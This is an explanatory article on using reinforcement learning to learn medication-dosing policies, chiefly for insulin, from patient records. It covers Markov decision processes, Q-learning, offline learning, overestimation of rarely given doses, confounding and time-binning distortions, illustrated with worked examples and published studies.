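# Reinforcement learning for medication dosing: from patient records to use on patients

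## What is a dosing policy learned from patient records?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a sequence of decisions that maximizes total reward over time. In intensive care, its main use through the 2010s was drug dosing. In *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care*, Liu, See and colleagues (2020) found 21 studies from 2010 to 2019, 16 of which dealt with choosing a dose. The program usually learns from records of the doses that past patients received and what happened to them afterwards. It uses these records to build a policy, a rule that maps a patient's condition to a dose. A hospital can then use the policy on new patients, with or without letting it keep learning from them.

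### One patient, one dose a day

Suppose an 80 kg man with type 2 diabetes is in hospital with pneumonia. (The numbers in this example are ordinary.) Under the Danish ward rules in *Summary of clinical investigation plan for The DIATEC trial*, he would start on 0.20 to 0.25 units of long-acting insulin per kilogram a day, or 16 to 20 units. His doctor orders 20. The next morning, before breakfast, his blood glucose is 190 mg/dL (10.5 mmol/L), which is too high, so the doctor orders 24 units and checks again the day after. Adjusting a dose step by step according to the patient's response is called titration.

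Long-acting insulin is hard to dose because it works for about a day and successive doses overlap. The amount in the blood takes several days on an unchanged dose to settle into what *The Basis for Weekly Insulin Therapy* calls a "steady state", a balance between what goes in and what the body clears. The man's reading of 190 therefore reflects a dose that has not yet had its full effect. A doctor who raises the dose every morning may find on day four that too much insulin is at work, a problem clinicians call stacking. Meanwhile, the infection clears, his appetite changes, and his need for insulin changes too.

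Dosing has a narrow margin for error in either direction. High glucose is associated with more infections, longer hospital stays and more deaths, though Endotext, an online endocrinology textbook, leaves open how much of this harm it causes and how much it is a sign of sicker patients. Low glucose can cause confusion, and in severe cases the patient needs someone else's help to recover. The American Diabetes Association's *Diabetes Care in the Hospital* (2024) sets the thresholds that most of this literature uses.

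| Blood glucose, mg/dL (mmol/L) | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Under 54 (3.0) | Level 2 low glucose; symptoms such as confusion typically begin |
| 54–69 (3.0–3.8) | Level 1 low glucose |
| 100–180 (5.6–10.0) | Goal for treated patients on general wards |
| Over 140 (7.8) | High glucose, by the hospital definition |
| 180 (10.0) or more, twice within 24 hours | Start or step up treatment |

Level 3 is any episode in which the patient's mental or physical state makes outside help necessary, whatever the glucose reading. A fasting reading under 100 predicts low glucose within the next 24 hours. The 2026 edition of the standards keeps the treatment threshold at 180, according to NEJM Clinician.

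A dosing policy that pushed hard towards normal glucose could harm patients. Doctors once hoped that lower glucose would be better, and an early trial in a surgical intensive care unit that aimed for 80 to 110 mg/dL cut deaths by 40%. Larger trials, including NICE-SUGAR, then found slightly more deaths with the tight goal than with a looser one (27.5% against 25%), and 10 to 15 times as much low glucose.

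Studies of insulin dosing mostly report time in range, the share of time that glucose stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL (3.9 to 10.0 mmol/L). For ward patients who wear a continuous glucose sensor, *An international position statement on practical approaches for inpatient continuous glucose monitoring* (Olsen, Spanakis and colleagues, 2026) recommends more than 60% of the time in range and none below it. The second target matters because a patient can spend 80% of the day in range and the rest dangerously low.

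### The case as a Markov decision process

Researchers write this problem as a Markov decision process so that a program can work on it. At each decision point, the patient is in some state *s*. The policy selects a dose *a*, the body responds, and the patient moves to a next state *s′*. The program also receives a reward *r*, a number that scores the result.

"Markov" refers to the assumption that the current state and dose contain all the information relevant to what happens next. A state of only "glucose 190" would violate this assumption, because the man's next reading also depends on yesterday's 20 units, his kidney function and whether he is eating. The state has to include these too. Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, point out that the assumption always holds if the state is the patient's entire history, but such a state may be too large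 to work with, so in practice someone chooses what to include.

*Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes one example, a system called RL-DITR that was trained on the records of 12,981 hospital patients in Shanghai. It divides each day into seven decision points, before and after each meal and at bedtime. The dose runs from 1 to 40 units and the reward from −1 to 1. Any glucose reading under 70 mg/dL scores −1, so a reading of 68 scores the same as one of 40, although 40 is an emergency and 68 calls for a glass of juice. The designers chose this scoring, which the mathematics does not require, and the program will optimise whatever reward they choose.

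A dose has consequences for days, so the program has to add rewards up over time. The sum is the return:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Wang and colleagues set it at 0.9. With seven steps a day, a reward one day ahead counts for 0.9⁷, or about 0.48, of an immediate one, and a reward three days ahead for about 0.11, which is rather heavy discounting for a drug whose doses overlap.

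The Q-value, Q(*s*, *a*), is the return that the program expects if the patient in state *s* gets dose *a* and the policy chooses every dose after that. Once the Q-values are right, the policy is trivial: give the dose with the highest one. Getting them right is the hard part, and the classic method is Q-learning. After each recorded step it nudges the old estimate towards what the step revealed:

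Q(*s*, *a*) ← Q(*s*, *a*) + η × (*r* + γ × max Q(*s′*, *a′*) − Q(*s*, *a*))

The learning rate, η (eta), controls the size of each update, and "max" is the highest Q-value among all the doses *a′* available in the next state. The textbook overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) derives this family of rules from Bellman's equation, which says that the value of a state is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state.

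Suppose that, for the man with pneumonia, each step is one day and the program's current estimate for giving him 24 units at a glucose of 190 is 3.0. The next morning his glucose is 150, which earns a reward of 0.6, and the highest Q-value for any dose in that new state is 4.0. The target for the estimate is then 0.6 + 0.9 × 4.0 = 4.2, which is 1.2 above the current estimate. With a learning rate of 0.1, the estimate rises by 0.12, to 3.12. The program repeats this update many times for every step in the data. The 4.0 is itself an estimate, and it is the maximum over every dose the program can choose, including doses that no clinician gave in that state.

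Other methods learn a policy differently. Wang and colleagues first train a model of the patient that predicts the next glucose reading, then improve the policy by running it on that model. The states, doses and rewards are the same.

### Learning with and without new patients

In its original form, reinforcement learning works by trial and error. The program acts, uses the result to improve its policy, and acts again. This is called online learning, and it has worked very well in games, where the worst a bad move can do is lose the game.

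On a ward, the same procedure would begin with a program that has no information about which doses work. If it could choose any dose from 1 to 40 units, it might well give 40 to a man who needs about 24, and it would have to try that dose or a similar one to find out that 40 is bad. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) calls such risks unjustifiable outside a formal trial. The Shanghai records also cover only about nine treatment days per patient, so a program that learned only from its own doses would have to expose many patients to its poor early choices.

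Offline reinforcement learning avoids this by learning from a fixed set of past records. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) defines it as training in which the program never interacts with the patient and nobody adds to the data. The pattern behind the dose choices in the records is called the behaviour policy. In hospital data, it is the combined habits of many clinicians, and nobody wrote it down. Q-learning can in principle use such data because its update does not depend on who picked the dose. However, Levine and colleagues warn that methods that can learn from doses chosen by others often fail when they get no new data.

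A third arrangement combines the two. The program first learns a policy from records, then continues to train on the results of its own doses. The second stage is called online fine-tuning, and the whole process is called offline-to-online learning. It is attractive for medicine because the policy already reflects roughly what clinicians know when it is first used on a patient. How well the fine-tuning will work is hard to predict. *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Ni and colleagues, 2025) reports that design choices that work well in one setting can fail completely in another.

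### Titration tables and imitation

Hospitals already have rules that turn a glucose reading into a dose. One that Wang and colleagues used for comparison adjusts long-acting insulin by the fasting reading: 2 units less below 80 mg/dL, no change from 80 to 109, and 2, 4 or 6 units more as the reading rises, with 6 added from 180 upwards. The man with a reading of 190 would go from 20 units to 26. *Screening and management of hospital hyperglycemia in non-critical patients*, a Brazilian position statement, describes a trial protocol that would raise his dose by 20%, to 24 units, if his glucose before dinner was also above 180. The gap between the two rules can be wider for other patients. A frail woman of 45 kg on 9 units, with the same readings, would get 15 units from the first and about 11 from the second.

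A table like this uses one or two numbers and ignores everything else about the patient unless a doctor steps in. A learned policy can use dozens of facts about the patient, and its training scores each dose by both the next reading and what happens over the following days. The table's advantage is that any nurse can check it in a few seconds, which nobody can do with a neural network.

Imitation is easy to confuse with reinforcement learning because both can start from the same patient records. In imitation, a program learns to predict the dose that a clinician would have given, which researchers call behavioural cloning. It needs no reward, and it learns to reproduce the clinicians' habits, including bad ones. Reinforcement learning uses the patients' outcomes, so it can in principle select doses that worked out better over those that were most common.

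Many real systems mix the two. RL-DITR's training combines terms that favour doses with good outcomes and a term that penalises distance from the clinician's dose, to keep its doses within a sensible range. Wang and colleagues report that the system's doses differed from the clinicians' by 1.10 units on average. This small difference shows good imitation, but it can't show whether the system doses better than the clinicians, because a better system would have to choose different doses.

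### Where the data and the tests come from

Much of the hospital work uses MIMIC, a family of public databases of intensive-care records from Boston. The third version, MIMIC-III, covers about 43,000 patients treated between 2001 and 2012, and has been succeeded by MIMIC-IV. The records come from real patients, but they only show what happened after the doses clinicians actually gave. If a policy would have given 30 units where the clinician gave 24, the records don't show what 30 would have done.

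Researchers have been learning dosing policies from such records for about ten years. A 2016 study did this for heparin, a drug against blood clots, and in 2018 a system called the AI Clinician did it for fluids and blood-pressure drugs in sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Trials on people are still rare. Frost and colleagues found that, of 50 healthcare studies of offline reinforcement learning from 2016 to 2026, 45 evaluated their policies only on old records, two used a simulator and three ran a prospective trial in humans.

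The standard simulator for insulin is UVA/Padova, a computer model of people with type 1 diabetes. Researchers can give its virtual patients any dose and see how their glucose responds. The US regulator accepts it in place of animal tests for insulin control algorithms, but human trials must still follow. The simulator can also generate records. Frost and colleagues let one program learn by trial and error on 30 virtual patients until it dosed competently, recorded its decisions as if it were the clinician, and trained offline policies on those records. They could then test the policies on the same virtual patients, which is impossible with MIMIC. However, these virtual patients have type 1 diabetes, so they differ considerably from a man with type 2 diabetes and pneumonia.

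### Advice, automatic dosing and continued learning

How much harm a policy's wrong dose can do depends on how the dose is checked before the patient receives it. RL-DITR shows its suggested dose in the hospital's ordering screen, and a doctor adopts or rejects it. If the system suggested 40 units for the man on 20, he would get the wrong dose only if the doctor missed the mistake or trusted the system too much.

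In automatic dosing by a fixed policy, the program sets each dose without anyone confirming it, and the rule stays the same until its makers replace it. Automated insulin delivery already works roughly like this. A glucose sensor, a pump and an algorithm adjust insulin around the clock, and Olsen and colleagues note that staff or patients typically need to step in only for meals. Most systems on sale use conventional control engineering rather than reinforcement learning, but they show that people will let a machine dose insulin unattended.

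A policy that keeps learning changes with the results of its own doses, so the rule a hospital tested in January may differ from the one it uses in March. The health examples that Gazi and colleagues discuss are mainly phone apps that learn when to send someone an encouraging message. If the timing is wrong, the person may delete the app. Experimenting with insulin doses is far more dangerous, though a hospital could let a policy keep learning and have a doctor confirm every dose.

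## Why can a learned policy overrate doses that clinicians rarely gave?

The Q-learning update uses the highest Q-value among the possible doses in a state, but that value can belong to a dose that no clinician gave in that state, in which case it is a guess. Researchers call the resulting mistake extrapolation error, and it is a major reason why a policy trained on old records can recommend a dose that no doctor would consider.

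The man with pneumonia had a glucose of 190 on 20 units. Suppose similar patients in the records received between 16 and 28 units. A neural network trained on these records still produces a Q-value for 40 units, because it is a formula that accepts any number. Training adjusted the formula to match what happened to real patients between 16 and 28 units, but there were no similar patients at 40 units to correct its estimate. If outcomes improved as doses rose from 16 to 28, the formula may continue the trend and score 40 units highest.

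*Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) named the problem and traced it to three causes. The records may contain no examples of the dose, or so few that chance distorts the estimate. For example, if a dose causes low glucose in 20% of patients, there is a 51% chance that none of three recorded patients had it. Training also minimises the average error over the records, so the network can fit rare doses badly even when it fits common ones closely.

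One of their examples is easy to adapt to dosing. Clinicians give a large dose when glucose is high and a small dose when it is normal, and both choices are right. The records hold one example of each. Suppose a method values a dose by its recorded uses in similar states. The only recorded use of the large dose went well. With a reward of 1 for treating high glucose and a discount factor of 0.9, the method scores the large dose at 5.3 and the small one at 4.7 in every state, so it chooses the large dose for patients with normal glucose too. Because the records contain no mistakes, they give the method no evidence that this choice is wrong.

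### Picking the largest estimate

The update takes the maximum Q-value across doses, which favours estimates that are too high over those that are too low. Suppose that ten doses are equally good and that each Q-value carries an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the largest of the ten is about 1.54 too high on average.

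*Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning* (Thrun and Schwartz, 1993) identified this overestimation as a main cause of failure long before anyone tried reinforcement learning on patient records. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015), simulations with normally distributed errors showed that the bias grows with the number of available actions.

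The figure of 1.54 is high for real dosing. If one dose is clearly best, the estimates for the others rarely exceed its estimate. The errors for 24 and 25 units will also be similar, because the same formula produces both estimates. If half of the variance in the errors is common to all ten doses, the bias falls to about 1.09. van Hasselt and colleagues proved that if the errors in a state average zero and their mean square is C, the largest of m estimates is at least √(C/(m − 1)) too high, even if the errors are not independent. For ten doses and C = 1, this minimum is 0.33.

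A policy learned from patient records is biased towards the doses with the least evidence because errors in Q-values are small for common doses and large for rare ones. If every Q-value were too high by the same amount, the ranking of doses would not change. Suppose that nine common doses have errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, while the error for one rare dose has a standard deviation of 1. If all ten doses are equally good, the rare dose gets the highest Q-value about 44% of the time. If it is worse than the others by 0.5, it still ranks first about 26% of the time, and in those cases its Q-value is about 1.25 too high on average.

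### Errors that feed the next estimate

The update then uses the inflated maximum as part of the target for the previous step. Call the bias from taking the maximum b. After one round of updates, the Q-values one step earlier are too high by γb, or about 1.4. The next round adds a new bias on top of the old one, which gives 0.9 × (1.54 + 1.4), or about 2.6, and the round after that about 3.8. The total approaches

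γb/(1 − γ) = 0.9 × 1.54/0.1 ≈ 13.9

In the Shanghai insulin system, the reward is at most 1 per step and γ is 0.9, so no return can exceed 10. A bias of 13.9 would be larger than the best possible return. Real training won't follow this sum exactly, because the sum assumes a new error of the same size in every state and every round.

Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, express the same idea as an inequality. The error in a Q-value after a round of training is at most the new error from that round plus γ times the largest expected error at the next step. They call this bootstrapping error, since "bootstrapping" means building one estimate on another. It can also distort the Q-values of common doses. If 24 units usually leads to a state in which an untried dose of 40 units has a falsely high Q-value, then the Q-value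 of 24 units will be too high as well.

In online learning, the program would give the 40 units, observe a glucose of 45 the next morning, receive a reward of −1 and lower its estimate. Fujimoto and colleagues point out that overestimates can be useful there because they lead the program to try actions for which it has little data. In offline learning, the program never corrects the overestimate because the records contain no outcome that contradicts it.

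Double Q-learning, a common remedy for overestimation, uses one set of estimates to choose the dose and a second to evaluate it, so an overestimate in the first set doesn't automatically carry over to the second. van Hasselt and colleagues found that it gave more accurate values and higher scores in several Atari video games. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) describes the widely used version as only partly correcting overestimation. A more basic weakness for untried doses is that both sets of estimates come from the same records, which lack data at 40 units.

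### Experiments with simulated robots

Fujimoto and colleagues tested the effect on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that learns to hop forward. In one experiment, two copies of the same algorithm trained at the same time on the same data, but only one of them chose the robot's moves. The passive copy did much worse in every trial, and its value estimates diverged. Both copies had identical data, so data quality can't explain the gap. Only the active copy could test its overestimates by trying the moves it overrated.

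In another experiment, the passive learner received a million steps recorded from a well-trained expert. It soon began to choose moves that the expert never made, its value estimates diverged, and it failed to learn the task. For a third dataset, the researchers added a lot of random noise to the moves to make them more varied, but the learner's estimates were still unstable and it performed poorly.

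Kumar and colleagues found the same pattern with a simulated running robot called HalfCheetah. After training on expert data, the policy earned negative returns while its Q-values were large and positive, and a bigger dataset did not solve the problem. Yet standard algorithms often did well when trained on completely random moves. Random moves are poor examples to copy, but the data include every kind of move, so the learner rarely has to guess a move's value.

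Levine and colleagues point out that performance in this experiment first improved and then fell sharply as training continued. Researchers using a simulator can see the peak and stop training there, but those working from patient records would have to treat patients using the policy to find it.

These results also mean that high Q-values are weak evidence of a good policy. In *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment*, Wanjari (2026) trained policies on MIMIC-III records to choose among 25 combinations of fluids and blood-pressure drugs, and judged them partly by how far the Q-values of their doses exceeded those of the clinicians' doses. The failed HalfCheetah policies could have scored very well on such a measure. Wanjari's method penalises unfamiliar doses, which should make its Q-values more trustworthy, but the measure still relies on the estimates it is supposed to check.

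The size of the effect is harder to estimate for drugs. The failure could well be milder for a single drug with a few dose levels. A daily insulin dose, for example, is one number that a doctor sets for perhaps nine days, while the simulated robots move several joints at once over hundreds of steps. However, Fujimoto and colleagues expect real problems to be harder than their simulations, and patients do vary more than simulated robots.

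### One odd dose and an unfamiliar patient

Levine and colleagues explain that during training only the dose can be unusual, because the program computes Q-values only for states in the records. Once the policy treats patients, its doses also change which states occur, so the states can be unusual too.

Suppose the man gets 40 units and wakes with a glucose of 55. The records contain other patients with a reading of 55, but nearly all were on much smaller doses, and many had stopped eating. Cutting the next dose by a fifth may have been enough for them, but it would still give him 32 units, which is far too much, especially while a good deal of yesterday's 40 is still active. The policy now has to choose a dose with almost no comparable patients in the records, so its second choice is less reliable than its first.

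The standard result on how such errors accumulate comes from imitation. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, consider a program that copies an expert over T decisions, each with a cost between 0 and 1. In the states that the expert's own decisions produce, the copy departs from the expert with probability ε. Then

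J(copy) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

where J is the expected total cost. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a simple explanation for the square. The probability that the first mistake comes at decision t is ε(1 − ε)^(t−1). If the copy never gets back on track, it can lose everything from that decision to the end, which is T − t + 1 decisions. Adding up these losses gives a total of at most about T²ε, and never more than T.

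The table applies this to a nine-day stay with an error rate of 1% and either one decision a day or seven, as in the Shanghai system.

| Expected extra cost, in bad decisions | 9 decisions | 63 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Each mistake affects only one decision (Tε) | 0.09 | 0.63 |
| The copy never recovers from its first mistake | 0.44 | 16.6 |
| Upper bound (T²ε) | 0.81 | 39.7 |

With seven times as many decisions, the cost of never recovering rises 38-fold.

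This is a worst case, and mistakes in insulin dosing are usually easier to correct. A nurse who finds a reading of 55 can give the man juice, the doctor can skip a dose, and the excess insulin wears off. Ross and colleagues show that the extra cost is at most uTε, where ε is the copy's error rate in the states that its own decisions lead to. Here u is the most that one wrong decision can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards, so it is small if the expert can put things right within a few steps. But getting a low error rate in those states requires asking clinicians what they would do for patients whom the program has already dosed, and a fixed set of past records doesn't contain those answers.

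The problem may be worse when doses are finely adjustable. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) constructs problems in which a mistake grows exponentially with the number of steps, up to a ceiling. In one proof, it grows by a factor of 17/16 per step, or about 40 over 61 steps. These problems were built to be hard, and the proof does not imply that human glucose behaves this way.

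These results all concern copying, where the program is given the expert's choice for every recorded state. Levine and colleagues treat the T² result as a warning for offline reinforcement learning, where the program has the harder task of estimating which doses were good.

### How much the records must cover

The support of a set of patient records is the combinations of patient state and dose that appear often enough to learn from. Theorists have worked out how much support is needed to guarantee that a program learns a good policy. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (Yin, Wang and Wang, 2025) lists the usual conditions from strongest to weakest.

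The strongest condition on the records, uniform coverage, requires every dose to have some chance of being given in every state a patient could reach. No ward meets it, since no doctor would give 40 units of insulin to a patient with a glucose of 60 mg/dL. A related condition, concentrability, limits the ratio between how often a policy would produce a combination of state and dose and how often the records contain it. The limit must hold for every combination and every possible policy. If a policy would produce a combination in 20% of cases and the records contain it in 0.1%, the ratio is 200. If the records never contain it, the ratio is infinite.

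The weakest of these conditions, single-policy coverage, requires only that the records include the states and doses that one optimal policy would use. Records of good care might meet it, but it is useful only for a program that stays near the recorded doses, as conservative methods try to do. In the Hopper experiment, the expert data nearly met the condition, but the standard algorithm failed because it still took its maximum over moves outside the data.

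Even a dose that clinicians sometimes gave in a given patient state may have too few examples in the records. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that the records give a policy's exact value under any reward only if they match the true probabilities of what happens next for every state and dose the policy uses. One example would be enough if a dose always had the same effect in the same state. But patients in the same state respond differently to the same dose, so an exact match could take an unlimited number of examples.

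### When the danger is small

A short horizon helps because errors build up over fewer steps. With b = 1.54, the formula γb/(1 − γ) gives a bias of 1.54 at γ = 0.5, 13.9 at γ = 0.9 and about 152 at γ = 0.99. For a single decision, such as a one-off starting dose, the Q-value does not depend on any later estimate. But for long-acting insulin, a very short horizon largely leaves out the overlap between today's dose and tomorrow's.

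Using fewer dose levels also reduces overestimation. In the example with equally good doses, the largest estimate is 0.56 too high with two levels, 1.16 with five and 2.16 with forty. *ADDQ* (2025) proves, for a simple test problem with k options, that the overestimation after n rounds of Q-learning is at least of the order of √(k log k)/√n. Going from 5 options to 40 raises this lower bound about fourfold. Grouping doses into a few levels also gives each level more patients, but the policy can't distinguish 31 units from 40 if both are recorded as "over 30 units".

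A learned policy can overrate rarely given doses even when there are few doses to choose from, if clinicians all dosed in much the same way. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) trained standard methods on data from a single policy playing Atari games, which have a limited set of joystick moves. The methods did worse than the policy that produced the data.

Variation in clinicians' dosing probably matters most. In two simple tasks, swinging up a pendulum and reaching with a two-jointed arm, Fujimoto and colleagues found that a standard algorithm learned successfully from 5,000 random steps. But according to *Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning via Balanced Replay and Pessimistic Q-Ensemble* (2021), a program trained on data from a single policy easily strays outside what it has seen. A ward that strictly follows one titration table produces data close to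 this kind. If every patient with a fasting glucose of 190 gets 6 more units, the records can't show what 4 more would have done. Records are more useful when doctors disagree about doses, although the reasons for their different choices can distort the comparison.

Ten times as many records of the same practice still contain no examples of a dose that nobody gave, and they can make the choice slightly worse. In the earlier example with nine common doses and one rare one, suppose the extra records contain only the common doses. The errors for those nine shrink from 0.1 to about 0.03, while the error for the rare dose stays at 1. If the rare dose is worse by 0.5, its chance of getting the highest Q-value rises from 26% to 29%, because the common doses are now overestimated by less. If clinicians occasionally give the dose, a larger dataset will contain more examples of it and the estimate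 will gradually improve. For a dose they never give, the program needs records from doctors who dose differently, or a trial.

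## What do treatment records hide or distort?

Clinicians notice things that nobody writes down. If one of these affects both the dose they choose and how the patient does afterwards, the dose will look better or worse in the records than it really is. This problem, called confounding, can make a dose's Q-value wrong even when the dose is very common in the records.

An invented example shows the size of the problem. A hundred patients have identical recorded states, including a fasting glucose of 190. Sixty of them are eating, and their doctors give them 20 units of insulin. The other 40 are not eating, so their doctors give them 8. The records don't include who is eating. Of the 60 patients on 20 units, 2% have low glucose, so a program that learns from these records will treat 20 units as safe for everyone in this state. Suppose that 20 units would cause low glucose in 30% of the patients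 who aren't eating. If a policy gives 20 units to all 100, the overall rate is

0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 30% = 13.2%

which is more than six times the rate in the records.

Conservative methods don't fix this problem. They mark down or avoid doses that few patients received, but 60% of the patients here received 20 units, making it the most common dose. More records, even from a million patients, would only make the 2% estimate more precise.

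Even a program that only copies the doctors' habits will make mistakes if it doesn't know who is eating. It would give each dose as often as the doctors did, including 20 units to 60% of patients, but it would choose the patients at random. About 8 in 100 patients would then have low glucose from the 20-unit dose (0.6 × 13.2%), compared with 1.2 in 100 under the doctors.

A few exceptions in the data would barely change the estimate. If doctors mistakenly gave 20 units to two of the 40 patients who weren't eating, the expected rate of low glucose at that dose would rise from 2% to 2.9%, still far below 13.2%.

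Confounding can also make a good treatment look bad. Doctors give the most blood-pressure drugs to the patients who look sickest, and more of those patients die. If the records miss part of what the doctors saw, these deaths will make the drugs look worse than they are.

The state has to include every factor that influenced both the dose and the outcome. Whether patients are eating is one such factor, and it can be recorded and added, but nobody can confirm from the records alone that no others are missing.

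### A partial check for confounding

Medical statisticians often use a check called covariate balance. They estimate how likely a clinician was to give each dose to each patient, then weight every patient by one over the probability of the dose they received. A frail woman who got a large dose when her chance of getting it was 1 in 10 would count ten times. After weighting, the patients on different doses should have the same average age, blood pressure and so on. If they don't, the estimated probabilities are wrong, perhaps because the model has the wrong form or an important factor is missing.

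Spear, Pope and Sebire (2026), in *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes*, applied this check to the standard sepsis problem, in which a program chooses among 25 combinations of fluids and blood-pressure drugs at up to 18 four-hour steps. They conclude that either the existing studies have a high risk of bias or the check is inadequate for so many decisions. In either case, they conclude, the studies cannot be considered statistically robust.

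The second explanation is quite plausible. Four steps allow 25⁴, or 390,625, possible treatment sequences, so very few patients share one and the averages become unstable. Passing the check would also prove little. Spear and colleagues describe balance as necessary but not sufficient, and the invented ward would pass perfectly because the recorded states are identical at both doses.

### A gain that disappeared when the reward changed

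Confounding can distort results even when the records include the confounder. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) studied 44,894 patients in a Korean registry who had had a stroke caused by a blocked blood vessel. The policies chose among six treatments, mostly combinations of anti-clotting drugs and statins, once in the acute phase and once at discharge. The reward was based mainly on the patient's score three months later on the modified Rankin Scale, which runs from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death).

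Rhee screened five families of algorithms and used conservative Q-learning, which lowers the Q-values of unfamiliar treatments, for the main analysis. Rhee then evaluated the learned policy with fitted Q-evaluation (FQE), which trains a model on old records to predict a policy's total reward. With a standard reward, the learned policy's estimated total was 0.0069 higher than the doctors' (p = 0.048). When Rhee added a penalty for patients who deteriorated in the first three days, the estimated difference rose to 0.0101 (p = 0.0002).

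One point on the Rankin scale equals 0.167 in these units, so the larger lead is about 0.06 of a point. Rhee takes a full point as the smallest clinically important difference. The gain was tiny from the start, but many readers could still have concluded from the p-value of 0.0002 that the policy was better.

The result also passed a common test for unrecorded factors, the E-value, which measures how strongly such a factor would have to be linked to both treatment and outcome to explain a result away. Rhee obtained 18.37, which would require a very strong link. However, the calculation used the gain divided by its standard error, so a high value can come from a precise estimate as well as from a large effect.

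Rhee then removed the patients' initial severity from the reward. A separate model predicted each patient's three-month score from 743 variables that did not include treatment. The new reward was the predicted score minus the actual score, divided by six. Suppose one patient is predicted to score 4 and scores 3, while another is predicted to score 1 and scores 2. The original reward is higher for the second patient (−0.33 against −0.50), although he did worse than expected. The new reward is +0.17 for the first patient and −0.17 for the second. The predictions explained 70% of the variation in outcomes, so the original reward mostly measured how ill patients were when they arrived.

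| Reward | Learned policy's lead over doctors | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Three-month score | +0.0069 | 0.048 |
| Three-month score and early deterioration | +0.0101 | 0.0002 |
| Three-month score, severity removed | +0.0033 | 0.132 |
| Both parts, severity removed | +0.0025 | 0.291 |
| One-year score (35,744 patients) | +0.0133 | 0.001 |
| One-year score, severity removed | −0.0004 | 0.843 |

Rhee calls the problem "reward-embedded confounding", but the mechanism is open to question. Both policies start with the same patients, so adjusting the reward by a prediction based only on facts from before treatment should shift both policies' values equally and leave the gap between them unchanged. The gap shrank, which suggests that the FQE model had not properly separated severity from treatment, even though severity was among its inputs. The new reward also dropped a separate penalty for death,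 and a different reward produces a different policy, so these changes may have contributed too.

Whatever the mechanism, a gain that depends this much on how researchers score the outcome is weak evidence for changing treatment. Other analyses also cast doubt on the gain. A method that estimates treatment effects without reinforcement learning lost 75% of its signal after the same adjustment, and a direct comparison of treatments found no significant reduction in further strokes. The adjustment may also have removed some real benefit, up to 27% by Rhee's more cautious estimate, but the gain would still be very small if that benefit were restored.

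The finding may not apply to all dosing problems. These hospitals already followed guidelines closely, which left little to improve, and 98.3% of the recorded patient features barely changed between the two decisions. Rhee's adjustment also works only for recorded severity, so it could not correct for who was eating in the invented ward, where nobody recorded it.

### Readings and doses in the wrong order

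Hospital records are irregular. A nurse may check glucose twice in 20 minutes and then not again for three hours. Most researchers average the measurements and doses within fixed time windows, a method called temporal binning. Of the 50 healthcare studies that Frost and colleagues reviewed, 43 used data resampled into regular intervals. Four-hour windows are standard in sepsis research.

Suppose an intensive-care patient is on an insulin infusion of 2 units an hour, and his glucose is steady at 150 until noon. At 12:10 it is 250. At 12:24 the nurse sensibly raises the infusion to 4 units an hour, and by 15:30 the insulin has brought his glucose down to 170.

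Averaging the records from noon to 16:00 gives a mean glucose of 210 and a mean infusion rate of 3.8 units an hour. If the program treats 210 as the state in which the nurse chose 3.8 units, that state includes the glucose reading of 170, which the nurse had not yet seen. The program then learns from information it won't have when it chooses a dose, which is called look-ahead bias.

According to Frost and colleagues, the usual remedy is to take the state from the previous window. The program then receives a glucose of 150, an infusion of 3.8 units an hour, and a glucose of 210 afterwards. This removes the look-ahead, but the nurse seems to have raised the insulin for no reason and the glucose seems to have risen in response, when in fact the reading of 210 prompted the increase in insulin.

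Frost and colleagues measured how often binning records into time windows reverses the apparent order of glucose readings and insulin changes, using data from 12,238 intensive-care patients on continuous insulin in MIMIC-IV. They found 39,342 cases in which a reading above 180 mg/dL came before an increase in insulin, and 2,049 in which a reading below 70 mg/dL came before insulin was reduced or stopped. Binning reversed the apparent order of over 70% of these pairs, and wider windows reversed more.

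The figure is high because staff reacted quickly, with a median delay of 14 minutes after a high reading and 8 minutes after a low one. If a reading comes at a random moment and the reaction follows 14 minutes later, both fall in the same one-hour window 77% of the time and in the same four-hour window 94% of the time.

Averaging also hides dangerous readings. Glucose values of 50 and 150 average to 100, which is normal. If the infusion rate changes several times within one window, the average may match none of the rates the patient received.

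### Testing the damage on virtual patients

Frost and colleagues couldn't use MIMIC-IV to determine whether a program can learn a good policy despite these distortions, so they used their virtual patients in the UVA/Padova simulator. The program that stood in for the clinician held each infusion rate for a random time between 10 minutes and two hours. They kept one copy of the resulting records unprocessed and averaged others over two or four hours. In another version, which they call interpolated, they split every decision into 10-minute steps, so an hour at one rate became six separate decisions.

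They then trained three algorithms on each version: behavioural cloning, conservative Q-learning and implicit Q-learning. The two Q-learning methods try to improve on the recorded doses while keeping to choices the data cover. Of the 30 virtual patients, 18 supplied the training data, six were used for tuning and six for the final test. The researchers repeated the training 50 times for each combination of algorithm and dataset.

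Conservative and implicit Q-learning clearly outperformed the program that had produced the data when they were trained on unprocessed records. When the records were grouped into four-hour windows, all three algorithms did worse than that program, and up to 60% worse than when trained on unprocessed records. Behavioural cloning did particularly badly on averaged data, with nearly all of its simulated episodes ending early because glucose fell below 10 mg/dL or rose above 600.

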